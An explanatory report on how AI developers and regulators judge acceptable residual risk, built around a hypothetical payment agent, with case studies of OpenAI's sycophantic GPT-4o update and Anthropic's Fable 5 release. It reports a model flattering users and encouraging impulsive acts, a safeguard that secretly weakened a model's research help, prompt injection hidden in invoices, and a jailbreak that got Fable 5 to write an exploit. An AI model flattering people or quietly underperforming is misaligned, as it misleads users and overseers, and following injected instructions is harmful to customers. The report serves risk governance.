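A limit on individual risk can also fail to reveal the risk of a disaster. Suppose the payment company has 100,000 customers and its agent makes 12 unauthorised payments a year. Each customer then has roughly a one in 8,000 chance of losing money to such a payment in a year. An overnight raid on 10,000 accounts, with a yearly probability of one in 1,000, would add only one in 10,000 to each customer's risk, less than the ordinary errors do. HSE addresses this problem with a separate criterion for large accidents. It considers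 an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site intolerable if the estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 a year. The payment company could likewise set one limit for single wrong payments and another for any event that empties thousands of accounts.

### As low as reasonably practicable

HSE tolerates a risk between its upper limits and one in a million only if the operator has reduced it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The test comes from a 1949 court judgment about a coal mine, quoted in HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*. The owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it, and may refuse a measure only if these are in "gross disproportion" to the risk. A measure is therefore still compulsory if the money, time and trouble only slightly outweigh the reduction in risk.

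HSE has no formula for gross disproportion, but its cost-benefit guidance lists rules of thumb that its nuclear inspectors use. For risks to workers, costs can be up to three times the benefits before they become grossly disproportionate. For risks to the public, the factor is two when the risk is low and ten when it is high.

The payment company could borrow the method, though HSE designed it for deaths and injuries. Suppose one unauthorised payment a month costs a customer $2,000 on average, or $24,000 a year in total. Requiring customers to confirm every new recipient would stop three quarters of these unauthorised payments, saving $18,000 a year, but would cost the company $30,000 a year. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject the measure. With a factor of two, the company would have to adopt it, because it would be required to spend up to twice the saving, or $36,000 a year.

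HSE's now-withdrawn *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers major chemical hazards, reduces the operator's task to two questions: "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?" These questions are useful to a company with few recorded failures because it can often answer them without knowing the risk precisely. If a safeguard costs $5,000 a year and would prevent between $4,000 and $90,000 of losses, the company should buy it whichever figure is right.

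The method is harder to apply where nobody has established good practice. HSE starts from recognised good practice and doesn't accept a cost-benefit analysis as the only argument or as a reason to fall short of that practice. It accepts that there may be no such practice for new or poorly studied hazards, and AI agents are in that position. ALARP also doesn't settle what to do when a risk remains too high after every reasonable measure. In those rare cases, HSE considers a ban. Britain prohibited the manufacture of 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen, in 1967 because no safeguard could reliably keep workers from breathing it in.

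### Comparison with an existing alternative

Comparing a new system with the one it would replace avoids having to decide how much harm is acceptable in general. The figures for Waymo's cars are persuasive mainly because people already accept the risks of human drivers. If clerks make four unauthorised payments per million tasks and an AI agent makes one, replacing the clerks with the agent looks like an improvement.

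Comparing the agent with the clerks is fair only if both do the same work. The clerks may have handled the difficult payments, which would make them look worse than they are. Even if the average error rates are equal, the agent could make far more mistakes on its worst day, because it could repeat one mistake across thousands of accounts before anyone noticed, while the clerks' mistakes are scattered.

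Total harm can also rise when the failure rate falls. If the agent is so cheap that customers give it five million tasks a month instead of one million, it will make five unauthorised payments where the clerks made four. And if the company compares each version only with the one before, small increases in risk add up. Ten updates that are each 10% worse than the last would make the agent 2.6 times as dangerous, so the company should keep the original comparison as well.

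### Who may accept a risk for other people

A customer who understands the agent's failure rate and chooses the agent for its lower fee has accepted a risk to their own money. Clicking "agree" on a long contract is much weaker consent. A supplier who goes unpaid because the agent sent the money elsewhere hasn't consented at all. The company decides for all of them whether the risk is acceptable, and it earns revenue if it decides that it is.

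Behrens and Özcan found that in nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk and companies have to prove that they meet it. AI developers mostly set their own level. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues that regulators should set the level through democratic processes, as the American aviation regulator did for catastrophic failures. Until they do, the paper recommends that developers state a level publicly, consult the public about it, and justify any large departure from the norms of other industries.

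Developers can make a good case for choosing the tests and safeguards themselves, by arguing that they understand their systems better than any official does and that a rule written this year may not fit next year's model. But this is a weak reason to let them choose how many people may be hurt. Deciding that one unauthorised payment a month is too many, for example, requires no knowledge of neural networks, and a new model doesn't change the answer.

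### Article 9 of the EU AI Act

EU law requires the remaining risk to be acceptable but doesn't say what level is acceptable. The European Commission's *Article 9*, which gives the law as amended in July 2026, requires a risk management system for "high-risk" AI systems. The provider, roughly the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It must then estimate and evaluate those risks for intended use and foreseeable misuse, add any risks that monitoring reveals after release, and adopt measures against them.

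Those measures must leave a residual risk that "is judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and for the system overall. The overall risk needs its own judgement because small risks add up. Suppose the limit is one unauthorised payment a month and the company has ten separate hazards, each expected to cause 0.3 such payments a month. Each hazard is within the limit, but together they are expected to cause three payments a month.

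Article 9 sets no numerical threshold for acceptable risk and doesn't specify who decides whether a risk is acceptable. The duty falls on the provider, so the provider judges first, and a regulator may later disagree. ISO and IEC's Guide 51 describes tolerable risk as the level people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society. If regulators read Article 9 that way, a provider couldn't defend its decision by citing only its own appetite for risk.

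Other parts of the article limit that freedom. Providers must test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" they defined beforehand, so they can't choose a pass mark after seeing the results. They must also follow Guide 51's order of measures, starting with design changes that eliminate or reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible". The design duty appears stricter than ALARP because it doesn't mention cost, although another paragraph refers to "an appropriate balance".

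Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. Read literally, it does not require residual risk to be judged acceptable when the risk is serious and no design change or warning could reasonably reduce it, although the judgement matters most for such risks.

Article 9's duties apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, and to AI built into products that other EU laws regulate from 2 August 2028, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The duties were due to become enforceable on 2 August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus took effect six days earlier and postponed them. Some guides wrongly say that Article 9 is already enforceable. The vocabulary adds to the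 confusion, because an EU law can be "in force" long before it is "applicable", and regulators can enforce it only once it is applicable, as Data Protection Report (2026) explains.

The stand-alone category includes AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). An agent that only makes payments is probably outside this category. If the company also let the agent decide who could borrow money, Article 9 would probably apply.

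### The safety margin

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have different duties, and can use a voluntary code to show that they meet them. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out what signatories must do about "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons. A developer must define its acceptance criteria in advance and may proceed only if the risk meets them with a safety margin. If the risk is too high, or soon will be, the developer must restrict, withhold or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and assess the risk again.

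The margin has to allow for three possibilities. The model may improve after the assessment. The assessment may be wrong, for instance because testers failed to bring out the model's full abilities, and any past inaccuracy in similar assessments makes this more likely. Someone may also get around the safeguards or switch them off.

For the payment agent, suppose the limit is one unauthorised payment a month. The company's past estimates have been up to twice too low, fraudsters may make the checks 1.5 times as leaky, and an update may make the agent 1.5 times as error-prone. If all three happened together, the true rate would be 4.5 times the estimate:

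2 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 4.5

highest acceptable estimate = 1 ÷ 4.5 ≈ 0.22 a month

Multiplying the factors may be too strict, because the past estimates could have been too low for the same reasons, which would then be counted twice. But the company would at least have to explain each factor. The code requires only an "appropriate" margin, so one developer could use a factor of 1.1 and another a factor of ten.

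The developer's report to the EU's AI Office must justify the decision, including the margin, and state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Stating these conditions is valuable because it allows later evidence to overturn the approval. For the agent, one condition might be a second unauthorised payment within three months.

Under the code, developers still choose how much risk to accept. CSET points out that setting the criteria in advance at least prevents them from adjusting their tolerance just before a release, although some developers have weakened their earlier commitments.

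### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

Under the code, developers should define their risk tiers by what a model can do, and may add estimates of risk. Most developers' own frameworks also rely on capability thresholds, such as whether a model could help a novice make a known biological weapon. A risk threshold instead sets a limit on harm, such as a given probability of a given number of deaths per year.

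A model's capability is easier to measure before release than its risk, but the risk also depends on who can use the model. Two equally capable models could pose very different risks if one were released to a hundred vetted laboratories and the other to a hundred million people. Campos and colleagues therefore start from a risk tolerance and work back to things a developer can measure. One tolerance they give as an example is a chance of no more than 10% a year that a language model enables somebody to damage critical infrastructure.

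Developers then choose a risk indicator, such as a score on a hacking test, and a safeguard indicator, such as the share of attacks that get past the filters. A model of how harm happens connects the two to the tolerance, so fixing any two of the three determines the third. For the payment agent:

harmful payments attempted × share the checks miss ≤ tolerance

If the company tolerates one harmful payment a month, its checks can miss at most 0.5% when the agent attempts 200 a month, and at most 0.1% when a new model attempts 1,000. If the company can't build checks that good, it must either limit the agent or admit that it is tolerating more harm. Campos and colleagues think AI developers are often in this position, because they have few safeguards against the most serious risks and can adjust little except the model's capability.

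The weak point is the model that connects the indicators to the harm. This is a simple multiplication for payments, but for biological weapons it depends on expert estimates, and similar estimates failed to predict the result of the laboratory trial with novices. Capability thresholds need the same estimates, though, because anyone who decides that a test score is safe is assuming how much harm would follow from it. Without a stated tolerance, outsiders can't tell what was assumed. Campos and colleagues say that developers in effect set their tolerance through the safeguards they choose, where few people can see it.

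### How developers describe the remaining risk

Developers mostly describe residual risk in words. In an October 2025 pilot report, Anthropic assessed the risk that its models' own misaligned actions would contribute to a catastrophe and called it "very low, but not completely negligible". The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before the company releases a model with high capability in a dangerous field. Under its own framework, Google DeepMind assesses whether safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable or manageable level. Nobody can compare these phrases with a numerical limit or with one another.

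Some developers leave a margin. OpenAI turned on its stronger biology safeguards for ChatGPT agent in July 2025 without definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold that requires them. Google DeepMind uses alert thresholds that a model should reach before a critical capability level.

Anthropic's most recent judgements on biology depend heavily on where the threshold is. It has one threshold for help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for novel weapons. It already treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold, and in November 2026 it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with that judgement but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. His doubt applies to the safety margin too. A company that knows roughly how fast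 models improve can set a margin that allows for steady improvement, but it's hard to say how wide the margin should be if ability increases in jumps.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their frameworks. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that the safety cases proposed for advanced AI tend to rely mainly on tests at the time of release. They write that an aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, not because test planes didn't crash. They also warn of "paper safety", where the document becomes a formality that confirms a decision already made. A safety case is more useful if it states the acceptance criterion and shows how the evidence meets it, because readers can then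 disagree with a particular step.

### NVIDIA's scores

NVIDIA has published a method for quantifying residual risk. Simkin and colleagues first rate a product's use, abilities and autonomy, and the highest rating places it in one of five categories. The payment agent's use in financial services would by itself put it in category 2, but an agent that acts without a user's approval belongs in category 5. An independent committee, such as NVIDIA's AI ethics committee, must approve the detailed assessment of any product in that category.

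The detailed assessment scores each hazard from 1 to 64:

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

| Factor | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Frequency | Very low 1, low 2, medium 3, high 4 |
| Duration | Transient 0.5, intermittent 1, permanent 2 |
| Speed of onset | Gradual 0.5, rapid 1, instantaneous 2 |
| Detectability | Easy to detect 0.5, hard to detect 1, latent 2 |
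| Predictability | Localised 0.5, uniform 1, random 2 |

A template shows how to record the result for a model that could spread disinformation. It lists three safeguards: a filter on toxic prompts to reduce frequency, a rate limit to slow the onset, and a hidden watermark to make the output easier to detect. The risk is rated 49 before these safeguards, and the residual risk is rated 5.

The scale can't produce a score of 49 because no possible score lies between 48 and 64. Each bracket can equal only 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3 or 4, so the largest product of the two brackets is 16 and the next largest is 12. Multiplying these by the highest frequency, 4, gives 64 and 48. A frequency of 3 gives at most 48.

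A score of 5 is possible only if the hazard began at 48, because the three safeguards don't change duration or predictability. If it began at 64, both of those would stay at 2, neither bracket could fall below 2.5, and the lowest residual score would be 1 × 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25. If it began at 48, the score could reach 5, for example as 1 × 2.5 × 2, but only if the prompt filter alone cut the frequency from "high" to "very low". That would need strong evidence, because the measured miss rates of AI filters vary so much. The template may be meant only to show the layout, but a reader could easily conclude that three common safeguards remove 90% of the risk.

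Even correct arithmetic wouldn't justify that reading, because the scores are ordinal, meaning they rank things without measuring the distance between them. "High" frequency scores four times as much as "very low", but the real frequency could be ten or ten thousand times higher. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that the common charts rating likelihood against severity can give the same rating to very different risks, and can even rate the smaller of two risks higher. He also showed that when frequent harms tend to be mild and rare harms severe, which is common, these ratings can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random.

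NVIDIA's formula has the same weakness. Suppose the payment agent makes a thousand $1 overcharges a month. The frequency is high (4), the losses are permanent and rapid (2 + 1), and they are hard to detect and uniform (1 + 1), so the score is 4 × 3 × 2 = 24. The overnight raid has a very low frequency (1) but the maximum on everything else, so it scores 16. The overcharges cost customers $12,000 a year. If the raid has a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year and would take $5 million, its expected cost is $50,000 a year. The smaller risk gets the higher score, partly because the formula doesn't measure the size of the loss.

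Simkin and colleagues accept that the exact score of a single risk means little and consider relative levels more useful, but Cox's objection applies to relative levels too. Scores will still rank two hazards correctly if one is worse than the other on every factor and somebody has checked the size of the losses separately. Scores can't show that a residual risk is acceptable, but they are a quick way to decide which hazards need a proper estimate first, and scoring requires engineers to write down what each safeguard is supposed to change.

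### A decision after one clean month

Suppose the payment company has set its limit at one unauthorised payment a month, and the agent has completed a million tasks without making any. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound is three a month, so the company hasn't shown whether the agent meets the limit or breaches it. If the criterion requires the company to demonstrate safety, the agent fails for now.

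Two more clean months would bring the bound down to one. But a good agent may not manage that:

| True rate of unauthorised payments | Chance of three clean months |
|---|---|
| 1 a month | 5% |
| 1 every two months | 22% |
| 1 every ten months | 74% |
| 1 every hundred months | 97% |

An agent twice as safe as the limit requires would fail this test more than 75% of the time. To be fairly sure of passing, the engineers need to build one at least ten times as safe as the limit requires.

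A different standard of proof would change the answer. If the engineers could defend the 90% prior confidence from the earlier Bayesian example, the clean month would raise it to 96%, and the company might reasonably accept that. The company should choose the standard before the month begins, because otherwise it can try several and report one that the agent passes.

On the same evidence, the company would wait if it applied the numerical limit but could go ahead if it compared the agent with the clerks it would replace. If the clerks make four unauthorised payments a month, their error rate is higher than the agent's upper bound of three. Waiting two more months would then expose customers to about eight more of the clerks' mistakes, compared with six from the agent even at its upper bound. This argument for going ahead depends on the accuracy of the figure for the clerks, and it ignores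 the chance that the agent will fail on many accounts at once.

The company could meet the limit with a partial release. Giving the agent only a third of the tasks would lower the upper bound to one unauthorised payment a month. The risk per task would stay the same, so this works only if the limit applies to total harm rather than to the risk per customer. A one-day delay on payments to new recipients would also reduce the risk per task.

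### Who pays for the remainder

If a company accepts a residual risk and the harm happens, somebody has to pay for it. Insurers have begun to exclude AI from their policies, though many businesses assume that their existing insurance covers it. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that remove generative AI from general liability cover. For some kinds of professional and directors' liability, the insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion that applies to almost any use of AI.

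For the payment company, general liability insurance would probably not help even without the exclusion, because it mainly covers injury and property damage, not a customer's lost money. The company would turn to professional liability, crime or cyber insurance, but those policies may leave unclear whether an agent's mistake is an error in a professional service, a theft or neither.

Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began to offer policies through the Lloyd's market in London that pay when an AI system performs worse than expected. Armilla tests the system first and insures against a fall below the level it measured, so a system that performed poorly in the test wouldn't qualify for a payout unless it got worse.

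Testing partly replaces the loss records that insurers normally use to set prices, but the price must also allow for uncertainty. Suppose an insurer has only the agent's clean month and starts by treating every failure rate as equally plausible. By the Bayesian method in the discussion of clean runs, its average estimate is one unauthorised payment a month. At $2,000 each, the expected loss is $24,000 a year, but at the upper bound of three a month it is $72,000. The insurer will want a premium above the first figure, or a low limit on what it pays. After a clean year, the two figures fall to $2,000 and $6,000. If the company then switches to a new model, the insurer has reason to return to the original price.

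Insurers can normally survive a large loss on one policy because their other policies remain profitable. That protection fails if thousands of customers use the same model and one faulty update affects them all. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* in November 2025 that the industry could absorb a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company, but not thousands of losses at once from one AI provider's mistake. The risk of such a common-cause failure helps explain why insurers limit or exclude the largest AI losses.

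Insurance moves the cost of a wrong payment without preventing it. An insurer can still make the agent safer by refusing cover unless the company keeps a spending cap, or by charging less if it does. But a liability policy pays only for claims that somebody makes and the company or a court accepts. In the earlier example of 12 unauthorised payments in a year, only three led to complaints that staff didn't blame on the customer. Insurance might pay for those three, and customers would bear the cost of the other nine.

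## How a continuing risk management process works

Insurance pays for some harm after it happens. The payment company can also reduce the harm by finding and correcting failures before they reach more customers. It has to keep doing this because its decision to accept a risk applied to one version of the agent, with the customers and attackers it had then. Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires a risk management process that continues throughout a high-risk system's life. NIST (2026) recommends the same approach to AI security, citing a mathematical proof that extends Gödel's logic to AI. An impossibility proof like this is a reason not to rely on one check before release, but it can't show how much harm later checks will prevent.

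### The NIST framework

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (January 2023) divides risk management into four functions. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) adapts the framework for developers of general-purpose models.

"Govern" covers policies and responsibilities, such as who may switch off the agent's payments. "Map" covers the system's purpose, its foreseeable misuse and how much risk the company will tolerate. "Measure" covers testing and tracking important risks that nobody can yet measure. Under "Manage", the company decides whether to go ahead, chooses safeguards and keeps monitoring. It also needs a procedure for responding to risks it didn't know about and a way to deactivate a system that isn't behaving as intended.

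The functions overlap in time. If monitoring reveals that fraudsters are hiding instructions in invoices, the company returns to "Map" to add the hazard to its register, and then to "Measure" to find out how often the agent follows them. In a passage of the framework that Barrett and colleagues quote, NIST advises organisations to safely stop working on and using a system if it is causing severe harm or poses a catastrophic risk, and to resume only once they can control the danger.

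NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary. NIST added a companion document on generative AI in July 2024, and a year later the White House's AI Action Plan called for a revision of the framework to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. That revision would affect which harms the framework mentions more than how it organises the work. The framework's main weakness for judging residual risk is that each organisation sets its own risk tolerance, so two companies can both follow it and accept very different amounts of harm.

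### Staged release

A staged release starts with a system that has passed its first assessment. The company gives it to a few users, or gives it few powers, and widens access as evidence comes in. Simkin and colleagues describe this as one way to slow a hazard down.

Suppose the payment company gives a new agent 5% of its tasks, or 50,000 a month. If a fault causes 400 unauthorised payments per million tasks, customers suffer about 20 in the first month instead of 400, and the company will almost certainly notice. If the fault causes four per million, the expected number is 0.2, and there is an 82% chance of seeing none that month. By the rule of three, a month with no unauthorised payments rules out only rates above 60 per million. So a small first stage can catch common faults with less harm to customers, but it will usually miss rare ones.

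Early users may also differ from later ones. Businesses that the company has vetted won't try to trick the agent, so their clean record is little evidence about fraudsters. Managers may also widen access just because the planned date has arrived. To prevent this, the company can set the conditions for each stage in advance, as a number of completed tasks and a maximum number of failures. It must also be able to reverse each stage. A developer that lets people download a model can't take it back, and Simkin and colleagues accept that there are fewer ways to reduce the risk of such models.

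### Monitoring

Monitoring uses logs, complaints, automatic alerts and checks with planted payments. It should produce a list of failures and near misses, and the exposure in which they occurred. It fails when nobody looks for the relevant behaviour, or not soon enough, as with the false police tip that Anthropic found more than two months late.

Investigators also need records to be kept long enough. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it began to require 30-day retention of all traffic on its most capable models, including business customers' data. The company wants the data to detect attacks spread over many requests and to reduce false alarms. To limit the loss of privacy, it logs every time a person looks at the data and, with few exceptions, deletes it after 30 days. But if the payment company deleted its agent's transcripts after 30 days and took 60 days to detect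 a fault, it would have lost the transcripts from the fault's first month.

### Triggers for reassessment

Staff can't reassess the whole system after every alert, so the company needs to define which conditions trigger a new assessment. NVIDIA repeats its risk assessment when the technology matures, a component changes significantly, operating conditions change, or a hazard occurs with high severity or frequency.

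METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve companies' published policies. Nine of them state when or how often the company will evaluate its models. The table gives examples from the versions METR reviewed in December 2025 and from two sets of government rules.

| | Review by calendar | Review by event |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | After six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements | Test performance rises as much as it would with four times the effective computing power |
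| Naver | Every three months | Performance increases sixfold |
| Microsoft | At least every six months | During and after the main training run, and before release |
| EU code of practice | Updated report at least every six months for a developer's most capable models | The reasons for accepting the risk may no longer hold |
| California's SB 53 | Summary of risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Release of a new or substantially modified model |

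OpenAI's policy also covers significant changes in how people can use an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it, even if the model itself hasn't changed.

A calendar review doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem, but it may come late. If a fault appears at a random time between six-monthly reviews, the next review is three months away on average. At four unauthorised payments a month, that is an average of 12 unauthorised payments before the review begins.

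An event can prompt a review the same day, but only if somebody notices it and agrees that it counts. Words like "significantly" leave room for argument when a release is due. Some changes are also very hard to notice. In Yang's experiment, a log entry was often the only sign that an older model had answered. Events therefore make sense as the main trigger, with scheduled reviews as a backup.

Anthropic's rule also catches small changes that add up, because it compares each model with the last one that had a comprehensive assessment.

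The payment company can choose a numerical trigger for reassessment and calculate how often it would go off. Suppose the trigger is a second confirmed unauthorised payment within three months, and staff recognise one in four unauthorised payments. If an agent averages four unauthorised payments a month, the trigger would go off in about 80% of three-month periods. If it averages one every ten months, the trigger would go off in about 0.3%. The trigger is a good one because it would usually detect the more dangerous agent and rarely cause a false alarm with the safer one.

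### Authority to restrict or withdraw

Someone with the power to act should promptly decide how to respond to a serious alert or a failed reassessment. The company could lower the spending cap, restore the previous version or withdraw the agent. Simkin and colleagues include all of these kinds of response, with deletion of the model as a last resort, and recommend emergency drills for staff. Nine of the twelve policies METR compared set conditions for halting a release.

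This part of the process fails when the people who see the problem can't stop the system, or don't believe they should. OpenAI's on-call staff traced suspicious activity to the company's agents weeks before the Hugging Face breach, but let the test continue. The payment company could allow any on-call engineer to switch off payments, and require a manager's approval only to switch them back on. That would cause some needless interruptions, so the company should also build narrower switches, such as one that blocks only payments to new recipients.

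Restoring the previous version is often the fastest response, but it brings back that version's faults. Fraudsters may also have found new tricks since the company last used it.

### Repair and retesting

Developers repair the agent by changing the model, its instructions or a safeguard, based on a diagnosis of the failure. A common mistake is to block the reported example without fixing the cause. After the repair, the company retests the agent on the case that failed, on variations the developers haven't seen, and on ordinary tasks. The results should include a new miss rate and a new rate of wrongly blocked payments.

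A retest can easily be too small. In the earlier example, the agent paid twice in 2% of cases where two invoices had the same number. If the repair did nothing, the chance of 50 clean test cases would still be:

0.98^50 ≈ 36%

The company needs about 3,000 cases without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the rate is now below 0.1%. It can simulate that many in a day. In real use, a pair of matching invoices appears only once in 10,000 tasks, so waiting for 3,000 pairs would take 30 months.

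### Revising the risk estimate

The company combines the retest results with the latest incidents and exposure to produce a new estimate of residual risk, which it compares with the acceptance criterion. Under NVIDIA's method, a product that moves to a higher risk category must meet the stricter approval requirements before the new version's release. Moving a model from transport to defence, for example, would require a business unit leader's approval.

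When a fault occurs far more often than estimated, the company should recheck every other estimate it made the same way. The easiest mistake is to revise only the entry for the fault just fixed. Suppose the company had estimated 0.1 unauthorised payments a month and then had four in one month. If the estimate were right, the chance of four or more would be about four in a million, so it is much more likely that the method of estimation was wrong.

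### What delay costs

If a fault causes harm at a steady rate, the expected number of harms is the rate multiplied by the time until somebody corrects it:

expected harms = monthly rate × (days to detect + days to repair) ÷ 30

At four unauthorised payments a month, with 60 days to detect the fault and 15 to repair it:

4 × (60 + 15) ÷ 30 = 10

If the company detects the fault in 30 days instead:

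4 × (30 + 15) ÷ 30 = 6

The detection time depends on how the company learns of failures. In the earlier example, staff recognised only three of 12 unauthorised payments as the agent's fault. At that rate, there would be one recognised complaint for every four unauthorised payments on average, which would take about 30 days at four such payments a month. If staff waited for a second recognised complaint before investigating, detection would take about 60 days.

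A rarer fault wouldn't necessarily harm fewer customers before the company discovered it. At two unauthorised payments a month, the first recognised complaint would take about 60 days instead of 30, but it would still come after four payments on average. To reduce that average, the company has to recognise a larger share of the failures. If it recognised half, the average would fall to two.

Switching off the affected payments also helps, because it stops the harm before the repair is ready. If the company did this within a day of detection, the total would fall from six to about four.

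None of this brings the long-run total to zero if new versions keep introducing new faults. Suppose a new version arrives every three months and brings one fault like this, which the company corrects in 45 days:

4 versions a year × 6 harms per version = 24 a year

The company fixes every fault and still averages two unauthorised payments a month, twice its limit. With no new versions, it would have had only six in total. Even with instant detection, the 15-day repair would allow two per version, or eight a year. To average one a month, the company would have to correct each fault within about 22 days, leaving only a week for detection. If versions arrived monthly and each fault remained in later versions until the company fixed it, the average would rise to six a month.

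In practice, the number of new faults will vary between versions, and some versions will remove old faults. But the calculation shows that updating less often can reduce harm as much as detecting faults faster. The company could skip an update that offers little benefit, unless it fixes a known security hole.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an updated version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users, and it completed the rollout the next day. The new version was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

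Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations were generally positive, and so was its A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model and the company compared their reactions. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they didn't explicitly report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but its release process didn't include a sycophancy test. The company had to weigh the favourable results against the testers' unease, and it decided to release the model.

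The A/B test, a form of staged release, measured whether people liked the model. This was the wrong measure because people often like being flattered, and giving the update to more users would only have made the measurement more precise.

The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial individually. One trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

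After the release, the process worked much better. OpenAI monitored early use and feedback, and by Sunday 27 April it had concluded that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI therefore took about three days to detect the problem and about two more to fix it fully. It had released five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly a year, so if it had waited for the next one, users might have had the flattering version for two months or more. But at ChatGPT's scale, even five days exposed a very large number of people to that version, including some who were asking for deeply personal advice.

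OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests and to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B results looked good. It planned to let volunteers try some models before release. It also promised to announce small updates and their known limitations. This last promise matters to companies that build on OpenAI's models, because they can't reassess their products after a change they don't know about.

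### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations because the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) said the company wanted to release models of this class widely one day. The company planned to test new safeguards first on an Opus model, which would be less dangerous if the safeguards failed.

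The restricted release gave defenders a head start. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in its Firefox browser while testing the model, and that the model helped a partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. By 22 May, Anthropic had learned that repairs were the bottleneck, and some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly.

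The same update stated that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models. Six days later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026) reported that Anthropic was making "swift progress" on such safeguards. On 2 June the company extended access to Mythos Preview to about 150 more organisations, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). On 9 June it publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class.

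Fable 5 has classifiers that detect requests about hacking and most of biology and chemistry, as well as attempts to copy the model's abilities, and pass them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic set the classifiers to flag too many requests rather than too few, and in early data they affected fewer than 5% of sessions. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test.

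The release came only 18 days after the statement that no safeguards were strong enough. The test results support Anthropic's view that the safeguards had improved, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that the company doubled the number of staff working on them in the month before launch. But neither the May statement nor the launch announcement gave a number for "strong enough", so outsiders couldn't check whether the safeguards had met a fixed standard. The restricted stage couldn't show whether they were strong enough either, because its vetted partners had no reason to misuse the model.

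Public use quickly produced new information. One safeguard made the model less effective at some AI research without telling the user. Willison (2026) describes a "huge outcry" over this policy. In response, Anthropic apologised and, two days after launch, made the safeguard visible. Hidden safeguards damage trust, and they also weaken monitoring because users can't report a wrongful restriction they don't know about.

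On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Amazon researchers had reported a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic could shut off access, but it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it had to cut off everyone.

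In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a widely used model, and that applying this standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases. It agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. Its later tests found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws. If those results are right, the suspension probably prevented little harm. But the government had to decide before the tests were complete, and if the jailbreak had been more serious, waiting could have led to considerable harm.

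Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The 99% figure covers only that technique and doesn't measure how well Fable 5 resists others. Government researchers tested the old and new safeguards, and access returned on 1 July. Bove (2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce" in the Fortune article *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

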